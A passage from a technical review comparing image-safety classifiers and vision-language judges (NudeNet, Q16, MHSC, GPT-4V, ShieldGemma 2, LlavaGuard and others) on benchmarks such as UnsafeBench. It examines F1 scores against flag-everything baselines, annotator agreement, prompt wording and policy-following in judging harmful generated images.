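| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 42.3 / 87.3 | 49.4 / 57.0 | 82.2 / 49.0 | 71.5 / 67.5 |
| SAFREE | 14.8 / 87.3 | 8.9 / 83.5 | 32.4 / 75.4 | 29.1 / 70.9 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 1.4 / 92.3 | 1.3 / 84.8 | 12.5 / 77.6 | 6.0 / 70.2 |
| EBSG | 16.2 / 97.2 | 11.4 / 96.2 | 42.5 / 84.2 | 9.3 / 97.4 |

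The methods rank differently under the two measures. SAFREE with SGF has the lowest NudeNet rate on all four sets, while EBSG has the highest safety rate on all four but ranks between second and fourth under NudeNet. SDD scores well with the vision-language model, but NudeNet flags more than half of its images on the two right-hand sets.

The main weakness of detectors, according to Kil and colleagues, is that "a low flag rate alone does not establish that the scene remains relevant". A method that turned every picture into noise would get a perfect score from NudeNet. On Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet flags 8.9% of RECE's images, the same as for SAFREE. But the vision-language model put 45.6% of the RECE images in the NotRelevant class, compared with 5.1% of the SAFREE images, so nearly half of RECE's images apparently showed no person at all.

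This doesn't explain why SAFREE with SGF loses its lead, however, since at most 7.6% of its images were NotRelevant on any of the four sets. On P4DN, the vision-language model classified 25.8% of the SAFREE with SGF images as fully nude, while NudeNet flagged only 6.0%. So at least 30 of the 151 images were fully nude according to the vision-language model but not flagged by NudeNet. Either NudeNet missed many nude images at the high threshold of 0.8, or the vision-language model wrongly classified images as nude.

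The safety rate counts both Safe and Partial images as successes, and the Partial class includes people in swimwear as well as people who are topless but wearing something below the waist. NudeNet may therefore flag a picture of a topless woman that the safety rate counts as a success. This affects even the unmodified generator. On UnlearnDiff, NudeNet flagged 92 of its 142 images and the vision-language model classified 91 as Safe or Partial, so at least 41 images were in both groups. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that the safety rate measures how often the generator avoids full violations, not how often its images contain no violation. Someone who wants a generator for a children's website would probably prefer NudeNet's stricter standard, or at least want the Safe and Partial images reported separately.

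For the other kinds of harm, the researchers used the 60 I2P prompts with the highest Q16 scores in each category. This makes Q16 a slightly awkward measure of the results, because its scores were also used to select the prompts. The first number in each cell is now the percentage of images that Q16 flagged at a threshold of 0.7, and the second is again the safety rate.

| Method | Violence | Self-harm | Shocking | Illegal | Harassment | Hate |
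|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 71.7 / 36.7 | 81.7 / 43.3 | 86.7 / 15.0 | 70.0 / 31.7 | 53.3 / 25.0 | 63.3 / 25.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 15.0 / 68.3 | 13.3 / 5.0 | 70.0 / 26.7 | 50.0 / 41.7 | 38.3 / 18.3 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| SAFREE | 21.7 / 73.3 | 21.7 / 36.7 | 18.3 / 81.7 | 35.0 / 35.0 | 31.7 / 28.3 | 36.7 / 43.3 |
| SAFREE with Safe Denoiser | 23.3 / 83.3 | 28.3 / 38.3 | 30.0 / 78.3 | 33.3 / 38.3 | 36.7 / 31.7 | 36.7 / 43.3 |
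| EBSG | 25.0 / 88.3 | 55.0 / 58.3 | 11.7 / 93.3 | 55.0 / 46.7 | 28.3 / 63.3 | 10.0 / 66.7 |

EBSG ranks first for shocking images, harassment and hate under both Q16 and the vision-language model. For violence, self-harm and illegal activity, EBSG still ranks first under the vision-language model, but another method ranks first under Q16.

The largest disagreement is over self-harm. Q16 flagged only 8 of the 60 images that Safe Latent Diffusion produced, the best result of any method, but the vision-language model classified only 3 of the 60 as Safe or Partial, the worst result. At least 49 images were therefore unflagged by Q16 and classified by the vision-language model as either clearly depicting self-harm or unrelated to it. The clear depictions would be failures by Q16 and the unrelated images failures by the generator, but the two counts don't show how many there were of each.

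EBSG's developers chose both the vision-language model as judge and the scoring rule under which EBSG wins, so the model's finer distinctions are not enough reason to trust it more. To check the model against human judgment, they had 20 volunteers classify 400 images and kept the 328 with at least three votes. The model agreed with the majority on 62.2% of these images with four classes, and on 82.6% with Safe and Partial merged. It found 32 of the 34 images that people considered full violations, the most serious class, but it put 85 images in that class, so most of those labels were wrong by the human standard.

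Agreement was higher for sexual images, at 93.0% with the two classes merged, though this figure is based on 43 images. The human check used images only from the unmodified generator, SAFREE and EBSG, so it can't show whether NudeNet or the vision-language model was right about nudity in images from SAFREE with SGF, where the two disagreed sharply. Kil and colleagues say that a difference in ranking doesn't show which judge is right about a particular image.

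### Four judges against human labels

Chen and colleagues used a larger set of human labels to choose a judge before comparing concept erasure methods. They generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts from I2P and three other sets. Three experts checked each image for nudity, violence and horror, and a majority vote set each label. The experts found at least one of these kinds of content in 42.3% of the images.

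The researchers then tested NudeNet, CLIP, MHSC (a set of small classifiers trained on top of CLIP) and a visual question-answering model, which they asked whether the image showed the content in question. They counted an image as unsafe if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.5. NudeNet can only be tested on nudity, where its accuracy was 81.8%. For horror, the other three compare as follows:

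| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.6% | 48.2% | 52.6% |
| MHSC | 73.6% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| Visual question answering | 89.3% | 94.8% | 83.8% |

The accuracies make MHSC look almost as good as CLIP, although it found only about one horror image in six. The three columns together imply that only about 29% of the test images were horror, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored about 71%. (In the full set of 8,015, the experts labelled only 21.5% as horror, so the test apparently used a different mix of images.)

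NudeNet's accuracy of 81.8% is also not by itself evidence that it detected nudity well. The experts found nudity in 16% of the full set, so a detector that never flagged nudity would be 84% accurate on that set. The proportion of images with nudity may have been different in the test, too, so this doesn't prove that NudeNet did worse than such a detector.

Chen and colleagues chose the visual question-answering model as their main judge because it was accurate and they could change what it looked for by rewriting the question. Its recall and F1 imply that about a quarter of its horror flags were wrong. They also found it more sensitive than MHSC, and noted that people disagree about abstract or artistic images. They still used NudeNet to count exposed body parts, because its labels and boxes are useful for counting and a yes-or-no answer about the whole image is not enough.

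## UnsafeBench: eight classifiers tested against human labels

Chen and colleagues compared judges on three kinds of harm, using images from a single generator. UnsafeBench covers eleven kinds of harm and contains both real and generated images, so it can show whether a classifier that works on photographs also works on generated images. Qu and colleagues used it to test eight classifiers, including NudeNet, Q16 and the Stable Diffusion safety checker.

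### How the images got their labels

The real images come from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion web images paired with their accompanying text. The generated ones come from Lexica, a public gallery of pictures that users made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Qu and colleagues searched both with 158 keywords, 12 to 16 for each category. Two annotators labelled each image "safe", "unsafe" or "not applicable", the last mainly for images too blurry or garbled to judge. If they disagreed, a third annotator voted and the majority decided.

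| Source | Collected | Safe | Unsafe | Not applicable (excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B (real) | 5,815 | 3,228 | 1,832 | 755 |
| Lexica (generated) | 7,117 | 2,870 | 2,216 | 2,031 |
| Total | 12,932 | 6,098 | 4,048 | 2,786 |

The exclusions removed 29% of the generated images but only 13% of the real ones. A deployed filter also has to classify images like the excluded ones, so the benchmark may make generated images look easier to classify than they are. The safe images are also unusual, because each turned up in a search for something unsafe. In the hate category, for example, the annotators judged 830 of the 990 images safe. Classifiers probably raise more false alarms on the benchmark's safe images than on ordinary photographs.

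The annotators' Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 limits how well any classifier can score against their labels. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the kappa applies to the choice between safe and unsafe, and 40% of images are unsafe, as in the final dataset. Two annotators would then agree on about 75% of images. If every image has a correct answer and the annotators err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 15% of the time, and the majority of three about 6% of the time. Against the majority labels, a classifier that was always right would get an F1 of about 0.92, and a fourth, equally reliable annotator would get about 0.77. The best classifier in the test, GPT-4V, got 0.709.

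This model is too simple, since people mostly disagree about borderline images, and some of those may have no correct answer. Still, classifier errors don't account for the whole gap between 0.709 and 1. The annotators may also share labeling habits that kappa doesn't measure, and a classifier trained on their labels can learn them.

### MHSC and LAION's detector

UnsafeBench tests five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models. The conventional classifiers are Q16, the safety checker, NudeNet (here the version that scores the whole image), LAION's NSFW_Detector and MHSC, which the paper calls MultiHeaded. The vision-language models are LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which are open, and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

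MHSC comes from *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by several of the same researchers. They wanted to measure how often image generators produce unsafe images, and found that most existing classifiers covered too few kinds of harm. To decide which kinds MHSC should cover, they generated 12,141 images from prompts likely to produce unsafe images and kept the 4,840 that Q16 flagged. They sorted these into 16 groups of similar images and derived five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. Because they kept only images that Q16 flagged, kinds of harm that Q16 doesn't recognise were unlikely to become categories.

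Three of the researchers then labelled 800 generated images, with a kappa of 0.49. They judged 580 to be safe. The rest included 48 sexually explicit, 45 violent, 68 disturbing, 35 hateful and 50 political images, some in several categories. The team used 60% of the images to train five small networks, one per category, on CLIP's image vectors, and kept 40% for testing. The network for hate was therefore trained on only about 21 hateful images. The small amount of training data may help explain why MHSC found only about one horror image in six in the test by Chen and colleagues.

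On its own test images, MHSC got an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for Q16 and 0.55 for the safety checker. But Q16 improved to 0.80 after the researchers trained it further on the same labelled images. Most of MHSC's lead over the original Q16 therefore seems to come from training on these labels.

The researchers then ran MHSC on 17,208 images from four generators, and it flagged 14.56% of them. The rate was 0.5% for images generated from captions of everyday scenes, 15.8% for toxic posts from the forum 4chan, 27.7% for prompts from Lexica and 50.6% for prompts the researchers had written to produce unsafe images. The overall rate depends heavily on how many images each set contributes, and would be 22% without the everyday captions.

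LAION's detector is also a small network on top of CLIP. As Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, describes it, it returns a score between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning NSFW, and people checked only some of its training labels. LAION reported an accuracy of 96.1% on 3,000 hand-labelled images, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). (LAION also had an earlier classifier with a different design, which *LAION-5B* (2022) credits with catching 96.45% of NSFW images, so "LAION's NSFW classifier" can mean either.)

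The detector's accuracy of 96.1% is a poor guide to how it will perform on other images. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran it with a threshold of 0.7 on images they assumed to be free of NSFW content. It flagged one of 11,685 images without people. It flagged 7.5% of a collection of web images of people, and its false-positive rate was 17.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. Many of the women it flagged were eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. A study that uses this detector to compare generators could therefore rate one as less safe only because it produces more images of women.

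### Blank cells and F1 scores

Qu and colleagues scored each classifier only on the categories it is supposed to detect, which they worked out from its documentation and training data. The safety checker and NudeNet have scores only for sexual images, and Q16 has scores for nine categories but not for sexual images or spam. A blank cell in the results therefore means that the category was outside the classifier's scope, not that the classifier scored zero. *Unsafe Diffusion* instead counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as misses for the safety checker, which probably explains much of the difference between the checker's F1 of 0.55 there and its F1 of 0.785 for sexual images in UnsafeBench.

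Qu and colleagues had to decide which of the eleven categories each classifier covers. They left Q16's entry for sexual images blank, even though Q16 flagged exposed genitals when its developers ran it on ImageNet. They assumed that GPT-4V covers all eleven categories because the list came from OpenAI, and inferred the same for LLaVA and InstructBLIP from the origin of those models' training data.

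The table gives F1 scores for three categories. In each cell, the first number is for real images and the second for generated ones. The last row is calculated from the number of safe and unsafe images in each category.

| Classifier | Sexual | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | 0.693 / 0.612 | 0.641 / 0.336 |
| MHSC | 0.692 / 0.815 | 0.247 / 0.533 | 0.320 / 0.225 |
| Safety checker | 0.833 / 0.727 | – | – |
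| LAION's detector | 0.783 / 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 / 0.596 | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.674 / 0.866 | 0.413 / 0.632 | 0.227 / 0.169 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 / 0.757 | 0.606 / 0.629 | 0.351 / 0.178 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 / 0.827 | 0.774 / 0.712 | 0.556 / 0.254 |
| A program that flags every image | 0.817 / 0.757 | 0.565 / 0.619 | 0.354 / 0.178 |

A program that flags every image catches all the harmful ones, so its F1 depends only on how common they are. Harmful images make up 10% of the generated images in the hate category, but 69% of the real images in the sexual category. On the real images in that category, the program would have a higher F1 than five of the seven classifiers that have a score, including NudeNet. NudeNet could still be more useful than flagging everything, because a few extra false alarms barely lower F1 when most of the images are harmful.

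Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers detect sexual and shocking images best and do much worse on hate, harassment and self-harm. Part of this ranking comes from differences in the share of unsafe images in each category. With both sources combined, the seven classifiers average 0.76 for sexual images, slightly below the 0.79 that flagging every image would score. The five classifiers that cover hate average 0.35, above the 0.28 for flagging every image.

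Over all eleven categories, GPT-4V scores 0.709, clearly better than the 0.570 for flagging everything. InstructBLIP (0.559) and LLaVA (0.549) score slightly below that. Qu and colleagues also tested the common combination of Q16 and NudeNet, which scored 0.665 on the categories it covers, not far below GPT-4V. This makes the free combination a defensible choice for a large study, although Qu and colleagues say it needs to improve.

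### From real to generated images

The safety checker's F1 falls from 0.833 on real sexual images to 0.727 on generated ones. Some drop is expected because a smaller share of the generated images is harmful (61%, compared with 69% of the real ones). A classifier that caught 78% of the sexual images and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones, whether real or generated, would score 0.833 on the real images and 0.816 on the generated ones. On these assumptions, the lower share of harmful images explains only a small part of the checker's drop.

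For hate, the mix of hateful and harmless images matters much more. With real and generated images combined, Q16 misses 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flags 17% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V misses 14% and wrongly flags 42.5%. If these rates were the same for both sources, Q16's F1 would still fall from 0.60 on real images to 0.43 on generated ones, and GPT-4V's from 0.50 to 0.30. The actual falls are larger, but the difference in mix alone accounts for more than half of each.

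These error rates also make the ranking on hate look less clear. Q16 has the higher F1, but GPT-4V misses less than half as many hateful images as Q16 does, which Qu and colleagues think may matter more to a platform. They describe 58 hateful images that both classifiers missed, including tattooed swastikas. That number is hard to reconcile with the error rates, since 14% of the 160 images in the hate category is only 23.

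Training data explains some of the differences between results on real and generated images. NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real images and do worse on generated ones, while MHSC was trained only on generated images and does better on them. But LLaVA, which was not trained to detect nudity in either kind of image, also does much better on generated sexual images.

Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by similarity and looked at typical examples to find out what caused the errors. Many of the generated images showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, such as a painting. Others were grids of smaller pictures, usually four or nine.

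UnsafeBench tested this explanation with a small experiment. The researchers took 20 real sexual images and 20 real violent ones that the relevant classifiers had correctly flagged. From each, they made six oil-painting versions of increasing strength and three grids of 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 pictures. They then discarded the images whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style got stronger and the grids got larger.

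The steady worsening supports the explanation, but 17 originals are very few. The classifiers had also got all of them right, so edits could only make the results worse. Where a classifier had only narrowly got an image right, almost any edit might have changed the result. Qu and colleagues also call it an open question whether an oil painting of a nude is still unsafe, and they decided to judge content and intention regardless of style. For someone who considers painted nudes acceptable, some of the "mistakes" would be correct answers.

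Qu and colleagues also altered the pixels of images that each classifier had labelled correctly. Random noise changed very few labels. With one type of change designed to fool the classifier, the five conventional classifiers got fewer than 1% of the images right, while LLaVA got 71% of the real images and 59% of the generated ones right. A classifier with a good F1 on ordinary images can therefore fail on images altered to fool it.

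### How the question changed GPT-4V's score

Qu and colleagues gave the vision-language models three prompts for each image. The first told the model to classify the image as safe or unsafe. The second added a definition of the relevant category, such as hate. The third also told the model to forget its own definition and use this one. They took the majority of the three answers as the final verdict for each image. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 with the first prompt, 0.68 with the second and 0.71 with the third.

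The prompt wording changed the result by 0.10, more than twice the gap between GPT-4V and the combination of Q16 and NudeNet. With the first prompt alone, GPT-4V would have scored below that combination. Each longer prompt also included the definition that the annotators had used for the category being tested, and no other definitions. Q16 and NudeNet did not receive these definitions, so part of GPT-4V's advantage may come from having them.

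Vision-language models answer in sentences, so Qu and colleagues trained a language model, RoBERTa, to classify the answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain. They randomly labeled the uncertain answers, about 0.1% of the total, as safe or unsafe. If a model refused to answer, they counted the image as unsafe because it had evidently triggered the model's safeguards. Counting refusals as unsafe makes sense for a filter, which can block any image the model refuses to describe, but it is riskier when measuring how harmful a generator's images are, because a harmless medical picture would be counted as harmful if the model refused to describe it.

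Cost was another obstacle to using GPT-4V, which took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images. At that price, classifying the 47,030 images that Xue and colleagues scored with Q16 and NudeNet would have cost about $940 for each version of the generator.

### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA further on 80% of UnsafeBench to create PerspectiveVision, an open classifier that covers all eleven categories. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. Each training prompt listed some of the categories in random order. If the list left out the category that an image violated, the correct answer became "safe". Users can therefore choose their own definition of harm, for example by leaving political content off the list.

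The UnsafeBench paper compares PerspectiveVision with GPT-4V and two simpler classifiers trained on the same images. One, like MHSC, uses small networks on CLIP's image vectors. The other, like Q16, compares images with learned text vectors. The table shows F1 scores on the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench and on five other datasets.

| Classifier | UnsafeBench | Q16's training photographs | MHSC's 800 images | Pornography | Self-harm | Violent behaviour |
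|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.675 | 0.986 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| Small networks on CLIP | 0.859 | 0.365 | 0.654 | 0.954 | 0.801 | 0.740 |
| Learned text vectors | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.931 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.577 | 0.991 | 0.924 | 0.921 |

The small networks built on CLIP do best on UnsafeBench but lose much of their advantage on other datasets, so they probably learned what was typical of this dataset and its annotators. PerspectiveVision generalizes better. Qu and colleagues report averages of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V on the five other datasets. The plain averages of the scores in the table are 0.815 and 0.789, which also put PerspectiveVision first.

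Both averages make the classifiers look better than they are, because the last three datasets contain only unsafe images, and a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. Only the other two datasets can reveal false alarms, and the classifiers score much lower on those. If Qu and colleagues left out the photographs with middling ratings, as Q16's developers did, flagging everything would score 0.73 on Q16's photographs, higher than any of the four classifiers. PerspectiveVision scores clearly higher than GPT-4V on MHSC's images, but those images come from the research group that built PerspectiveVision, so MHSC's definition of harm may resemble the one PerspectiveVision learned.

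### Newer classifiers on the same images

The vision-language models tested date from 2023, and most of the conventional classifiers are older. Their ranking is out of date, but it still matters for interpreting studies that used them. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of models that screen text, images, audio and video, found that large general-purpose models now moderate content well without special training.

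Results for newer classifiers on UnsafeBench itself vary widely. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) gives F1 scores for six models on 2,037 of its images:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| PerceptGuard (the paper's own model) | 0.847 |
| GR-Omni | 0.818 |
| Shieldstral | 0.752 |
| SingGuard | 0.717 |
| Nemotron | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.233 |

If these images have the same mix as the full dataset, the last two models score well below a program that flags everything. The best score, from PerceptGuard, is almost the same as PerspectiveVision's 0.844 on a similar number of images, although PerceptGuard is about two years newer. PerspectiveVision had the benefit of training on labels from the same annotators. Both may also be approaching the limit set by disagreement between the annotators.

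The choice of settings remains important. Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, tested several classifiers on the 1,054 images in the sexual category. They work for a company that develops a competing product, and they acknowledge that nobody has independently verified their results. They measured an F1 of 0.767 for ShieldGemma 2, Google's image classifier, while its developers had reported 0.642 for the same category. They suggest that the threshold, prompt wording or image selection could explain the difference. ShieldGemma 2's accuracy in their test was 64.8%, the same as it would get by flagging every image, since 683 of the 1,054 images are unsafe.

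The effects of coverage, the mix of images and the wording of the question should therefore persist in newer models than those Qu and colleagues tested. *Omni-UBench* also warns that a high safety score can come from indiscriminate flagging. The difference between real and generated images is less certain to persist in its current form, because nearly all the Lexica images came from Stable Diffusion, a limitation Qu and colleagues acknowledge. A generator that produces convincing photographs one at a time would avoid both the painterly style and the grids, but could have other traits that mislead a classifier.

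## Vision-language models as judges, and harmfulness scores

NudeNet and Q16 can detect only what they were trained to detect. A vision-language model can instead be given a written definition of harm with each image, so a researcher can treat medical nudity as harmless just by editing the definition. The drawback is that the wording affects the results, as it did for GPT-4V in UnsafeBench.

### From a written policy to a score

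Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes one such judge, a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters. It takes an image followed by a short text containing an instruction to apply the policy literally, a single policy, and the question of whether the image violates it. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". The default policy on sexual content forbids images of explicit or graphic sexual acts, including pornography and erotic nudity. Two other default policies cover violence and dangerous content such as bomb-making, and users can also write their own policies.

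The simplest way to use the answer is to read the first word. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it picks one, so ShieldGemma 2 can also turn the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score:

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

With the settings T = 1 and α = 0, the score is the share of "Yes" in the combined probability of the two words. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.30, with 0.10 left for other words, the score is 0.67. Raising T to 2 lowers the score to 0.59, while keeping T at 1 and raising α to 0.1 lowers it to 0.64. A filter with a threshold of 0.65 would therefore block the image only with the original settings.

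Some judges return more than a yes or no. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that gives a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a written reason. Its default policy has nine categories of harm, each listing what an image should not show and what it can. Users can move items between the two lists or permit a whole category. Researchers can also tell a judge to answer from the viewpoint of a particular culture.

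A written policy can help a model distinguish images that merely show a sensitive topic from images that violate the policy. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, it placed about 36,000 images under weapons or substance abuse but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. Across all categories, it rated 1.5% of ImageNet unsafe, half the share that Q16 had flagged. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that Q16 had failed to distinguish harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

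People who reviewed a sample of LlavaGuard's assessments agreed with 88% of its ratings and 81% of its explanations. The explanations also deserve less trust because a model wrote the ones in LlavaGuard's training data, while people supplied the ratings and categories.

### Each developer's model wins its own test

Helff and colleagues compared LlavaGuard with other judges on test examples from their own dataset of photographs and web images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe images that a judge flags and the share of safe images that it passes. The researchers also tested "policy exceptions" by declaring an unsafe image's category permitted, so that the correct answer became "safe". The last column is calculated from the paper's combined score for balanced accuracy and policy exceptions.

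| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe images flagged | Policy exceptions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 90.8% | 91.4% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 82% |
| ImageGuard | 71.0% | 83.3% | 17% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 66.9% | 45.2% | 55% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.3% | 0.6% | 100% |

For ImageGuard and OpenAI's moderation model, the last two columns add up to 100%. We would expect this from a judge that ignores the change of policy, since it gets an exception right only if it would have missed the image anyway. Llama Guard 3 gets the exceptions right because it flags almost nothing. It would be useless as a filter here, but its combined score of 66.9% is higher than the 60.2% for OpenAI's model.

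ImageGuard does much better on the test its developers designed. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues collected 68,000 labelled images and trained ImageGuard on most of them. Two people labelled each image, and a third was brought in if they disagreed. The part of the test covering sexual, violent, hateful and similar content required a judge to name the right category as well as recognise the harm. ImageGuard's F1 there was 0.779, compared with 0.470 for GPT-4o and 0.400 for LlavaGuard.

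Li and colleagues also used three datasets from elsewhere. The last row below is calculated from the mix of safe and unsafe images that each dataset's developers reported.

| Judge | MHSC's images | Q16's training photographs | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHSC | 0.942 | 0.175 | 0.500 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.530 | 0.666 | 0.537 |
| GPT-4o | 0.625 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| ImageGuard | 0.689 | 0.704 | 0.683 |
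| A program that flags every image | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

MHSC is excellent on its own images, possibly because they include its training images, but poor on the photographs. ImageGuard is the most consistent, which is better evidence that it works than its score on its own test, but it does slightly worse on the photographs than a program that flags every image.

Yet another model, ShieldGemma 2, did best in Google's test. On about 500 synthetic images for each of its three policies, it had an F1 of 0.886 for sexual content, 0.937 for dangerous content and 0.850 for violence, ahead of LlavaGuard and GPT-4o mini each time. With its original policy, LlavaGuard caught all the dangerous images with a precision of 67%. Since 67% of the images were dangerous, it must have flagged practically every image, including the safe ones. Its F1 rose from 0.803 to 0.858 when the researchers gave it Google's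 policy instead.

Google also relabelled part of UnsafeBench according to its own policies. This left so few violent and dangerous images that, for those categories, the team replaced F1 with the rate at which each judge correctly passed harmless images. LlavaGuard with its original policy passed only 13% of the images that did not violate Google's violence policy, while ShieldGemma 2 passed 96%. LlavaGuard was applying a stricter definition of violence than Google's, so many of its apparent errors come from the difference in policy.

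The relabelling may also explain why Panchal and colleagues measured a higher F1 for ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench's sexual images than Google did. Google's figure measures agreement with new labels on a selection of the images.

### The same image under different policies

A judge that follows its written policy should change its verdict when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images and 2,000 image-policy pairs. For example, a picture of exposed nudity in a medical setting might be acceptable on an education site but not in a family app. Nearly every image was paired with at least one policy that allowed it and one that blocked it, so a judge that always gave the same verdict on an image could not do well.

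Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical context. Fixed rules then turned the majority's answers into a verdict under each policy. The "policy shift score" in the table gives a judge credit only when it correctly handles a change of policy for the same image.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
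| People | 89.0% | 90.1% | – |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B (the paper's own model) | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 53.4% | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 61.0% | 2.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 36.1% | 4.5% |

The correct verdict was "unsafe" for about half the images, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is barely more accurate than that, but its F1 is higher than GPT-5.4's because it flags so many images as unsafe.

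SafeGuard-VL's low score is more surprising because its developers designed it for changing policies. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), they reported that it outperformed earlier methods on their own benchmark. PolicyShiftGuard has a similar advantage, because its training labels came from the same kind of rules as the test labels. On policies it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 69.9%, below Gemini's 78.3%, but its policy shift score was higher than Gemini's.

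A study that reports only that "GPT-5.4 judged the images" leaves out the definition of harm. Readers need the text of the policy the model was given and some evidence that the model followed it.

### Four numbers called a harmfulness score

Once a judge has examined the images, a study may report any of the following as their harmfulness.

| Number | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure the judge is that one image is harmful | ShieldGemma 2's score, calculated from "Yes" and "No" |
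| Severity grade | How bad the content of one image is | The human labels for LlavaGuard, from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe" |
| Mean | The average confidence or grade over a set of images | An average severity of 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Flag rate | The share of a set that the judge marks as harmful | Six of ten images flagged, or 0.6 |

ShieldGemma 2's confidence, like that of OpenAI's moderation model, doesn't measure severity. The model only chooses between "Yes" and "No", and the labels in its training data don't mark one violation as worse than another. Photographs of a nosebleed and a massacre could both score 0.99 under a policy against showing any blood, but the score for the same nosebleed photograph should drop towards 0 under a policy that forbids only extreme gore.

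Averaging a judge's confidences doesn't measure severity. If the judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the images it scores at 0.7 are harmful. Its mean score then estimates the share of images that are harmful, which is much closer to a flag rate than to an average severity.

Severity grades do contain the missing information, but a mean can hide it. Here are two invented sets of ten images:

| Grade | Images in set A | Images in set B |
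|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmless) | 0 | 6 |
| 1 (mild) | 6 | 0 |
| 2 (moderate) | 4 | 1 |
| 3 (serious) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (severe) | 0 | 3 |
| Mean grade | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The means are identical, but set B has three severe images and set A has none. Set A looks worse if a study flags every image graded 1 or higher (100% against 40%), but set B looks worse if the study flags only grades 3 and 4 (30% against 0%). The mean also treats four mild images as equivalent to one severe image, which few moderators would accept. Publishing the number of images at each grade avoids these problems and takes little space.

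### A study that changed its judge

The "unsafe score" in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is a flag rate. The researchers gave 1,184 prompts to two diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, and five multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system. Each model made ten images per prompt, 82,880 in all, with external filters switched off. A model's unsafe score for a prompt is the share of those ten images that the judge flagged.

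To choose the judge, two people labelled 400 of the images and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their kappa before the discussion was 0.786, compared with 0.47 for UnsafeBench. OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with the final labels on 89.2% of the images, MHSC on 73.5% and the Stable Diffusion safety checker on 59.0%. The safety checker's low agreement is unsurprising, since the study also covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political images.

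With 400 images, chance is unlikely to explain the API's lead. But 89.2% is raw agreement, which includes agreement expected by chance, and that depends on how many of the images were harmful. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.74 if people and the API each called 30% of the images harmful, but about 0.40 if each called 10% harmful. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), automatic judges of written answers, not images, had an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 averaged over the classes, but their kappa with people was only 0.20 to 0.30 when they had no reference answers.

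The 89.2% is also much higher than the 66.9% that Helff and colleagues measured for OpenAI's moderation model. One figure is raw agreement and the other is balanced accuracy, and the images differed too. LlavaGuard's test set was balanced across categories that include hate, which OpenAI's model does not check for in images. Neither percentage is a general accuracy figure that other studies can quote.

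The multimodal models produced more unsafe images than the diffusion models on all five sets of prompts, according to the Moderation API. On the set with the longest descriptions, the diffusion models scored 0.280 (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large) and 0.200 (its faster Turbo variant), while the multimodal models ranged from 0.300 (TokenFlow) to 0.613 (Janus Pro).

Leng and colleagues scored the images again with MHSC. The two group averages below are calculated from their results for each model.

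| Prompt set | Diffusion models, average | Multimodal models, average | Lowest multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 0.077 | 0.158 | TokenFlow, 0.082 |
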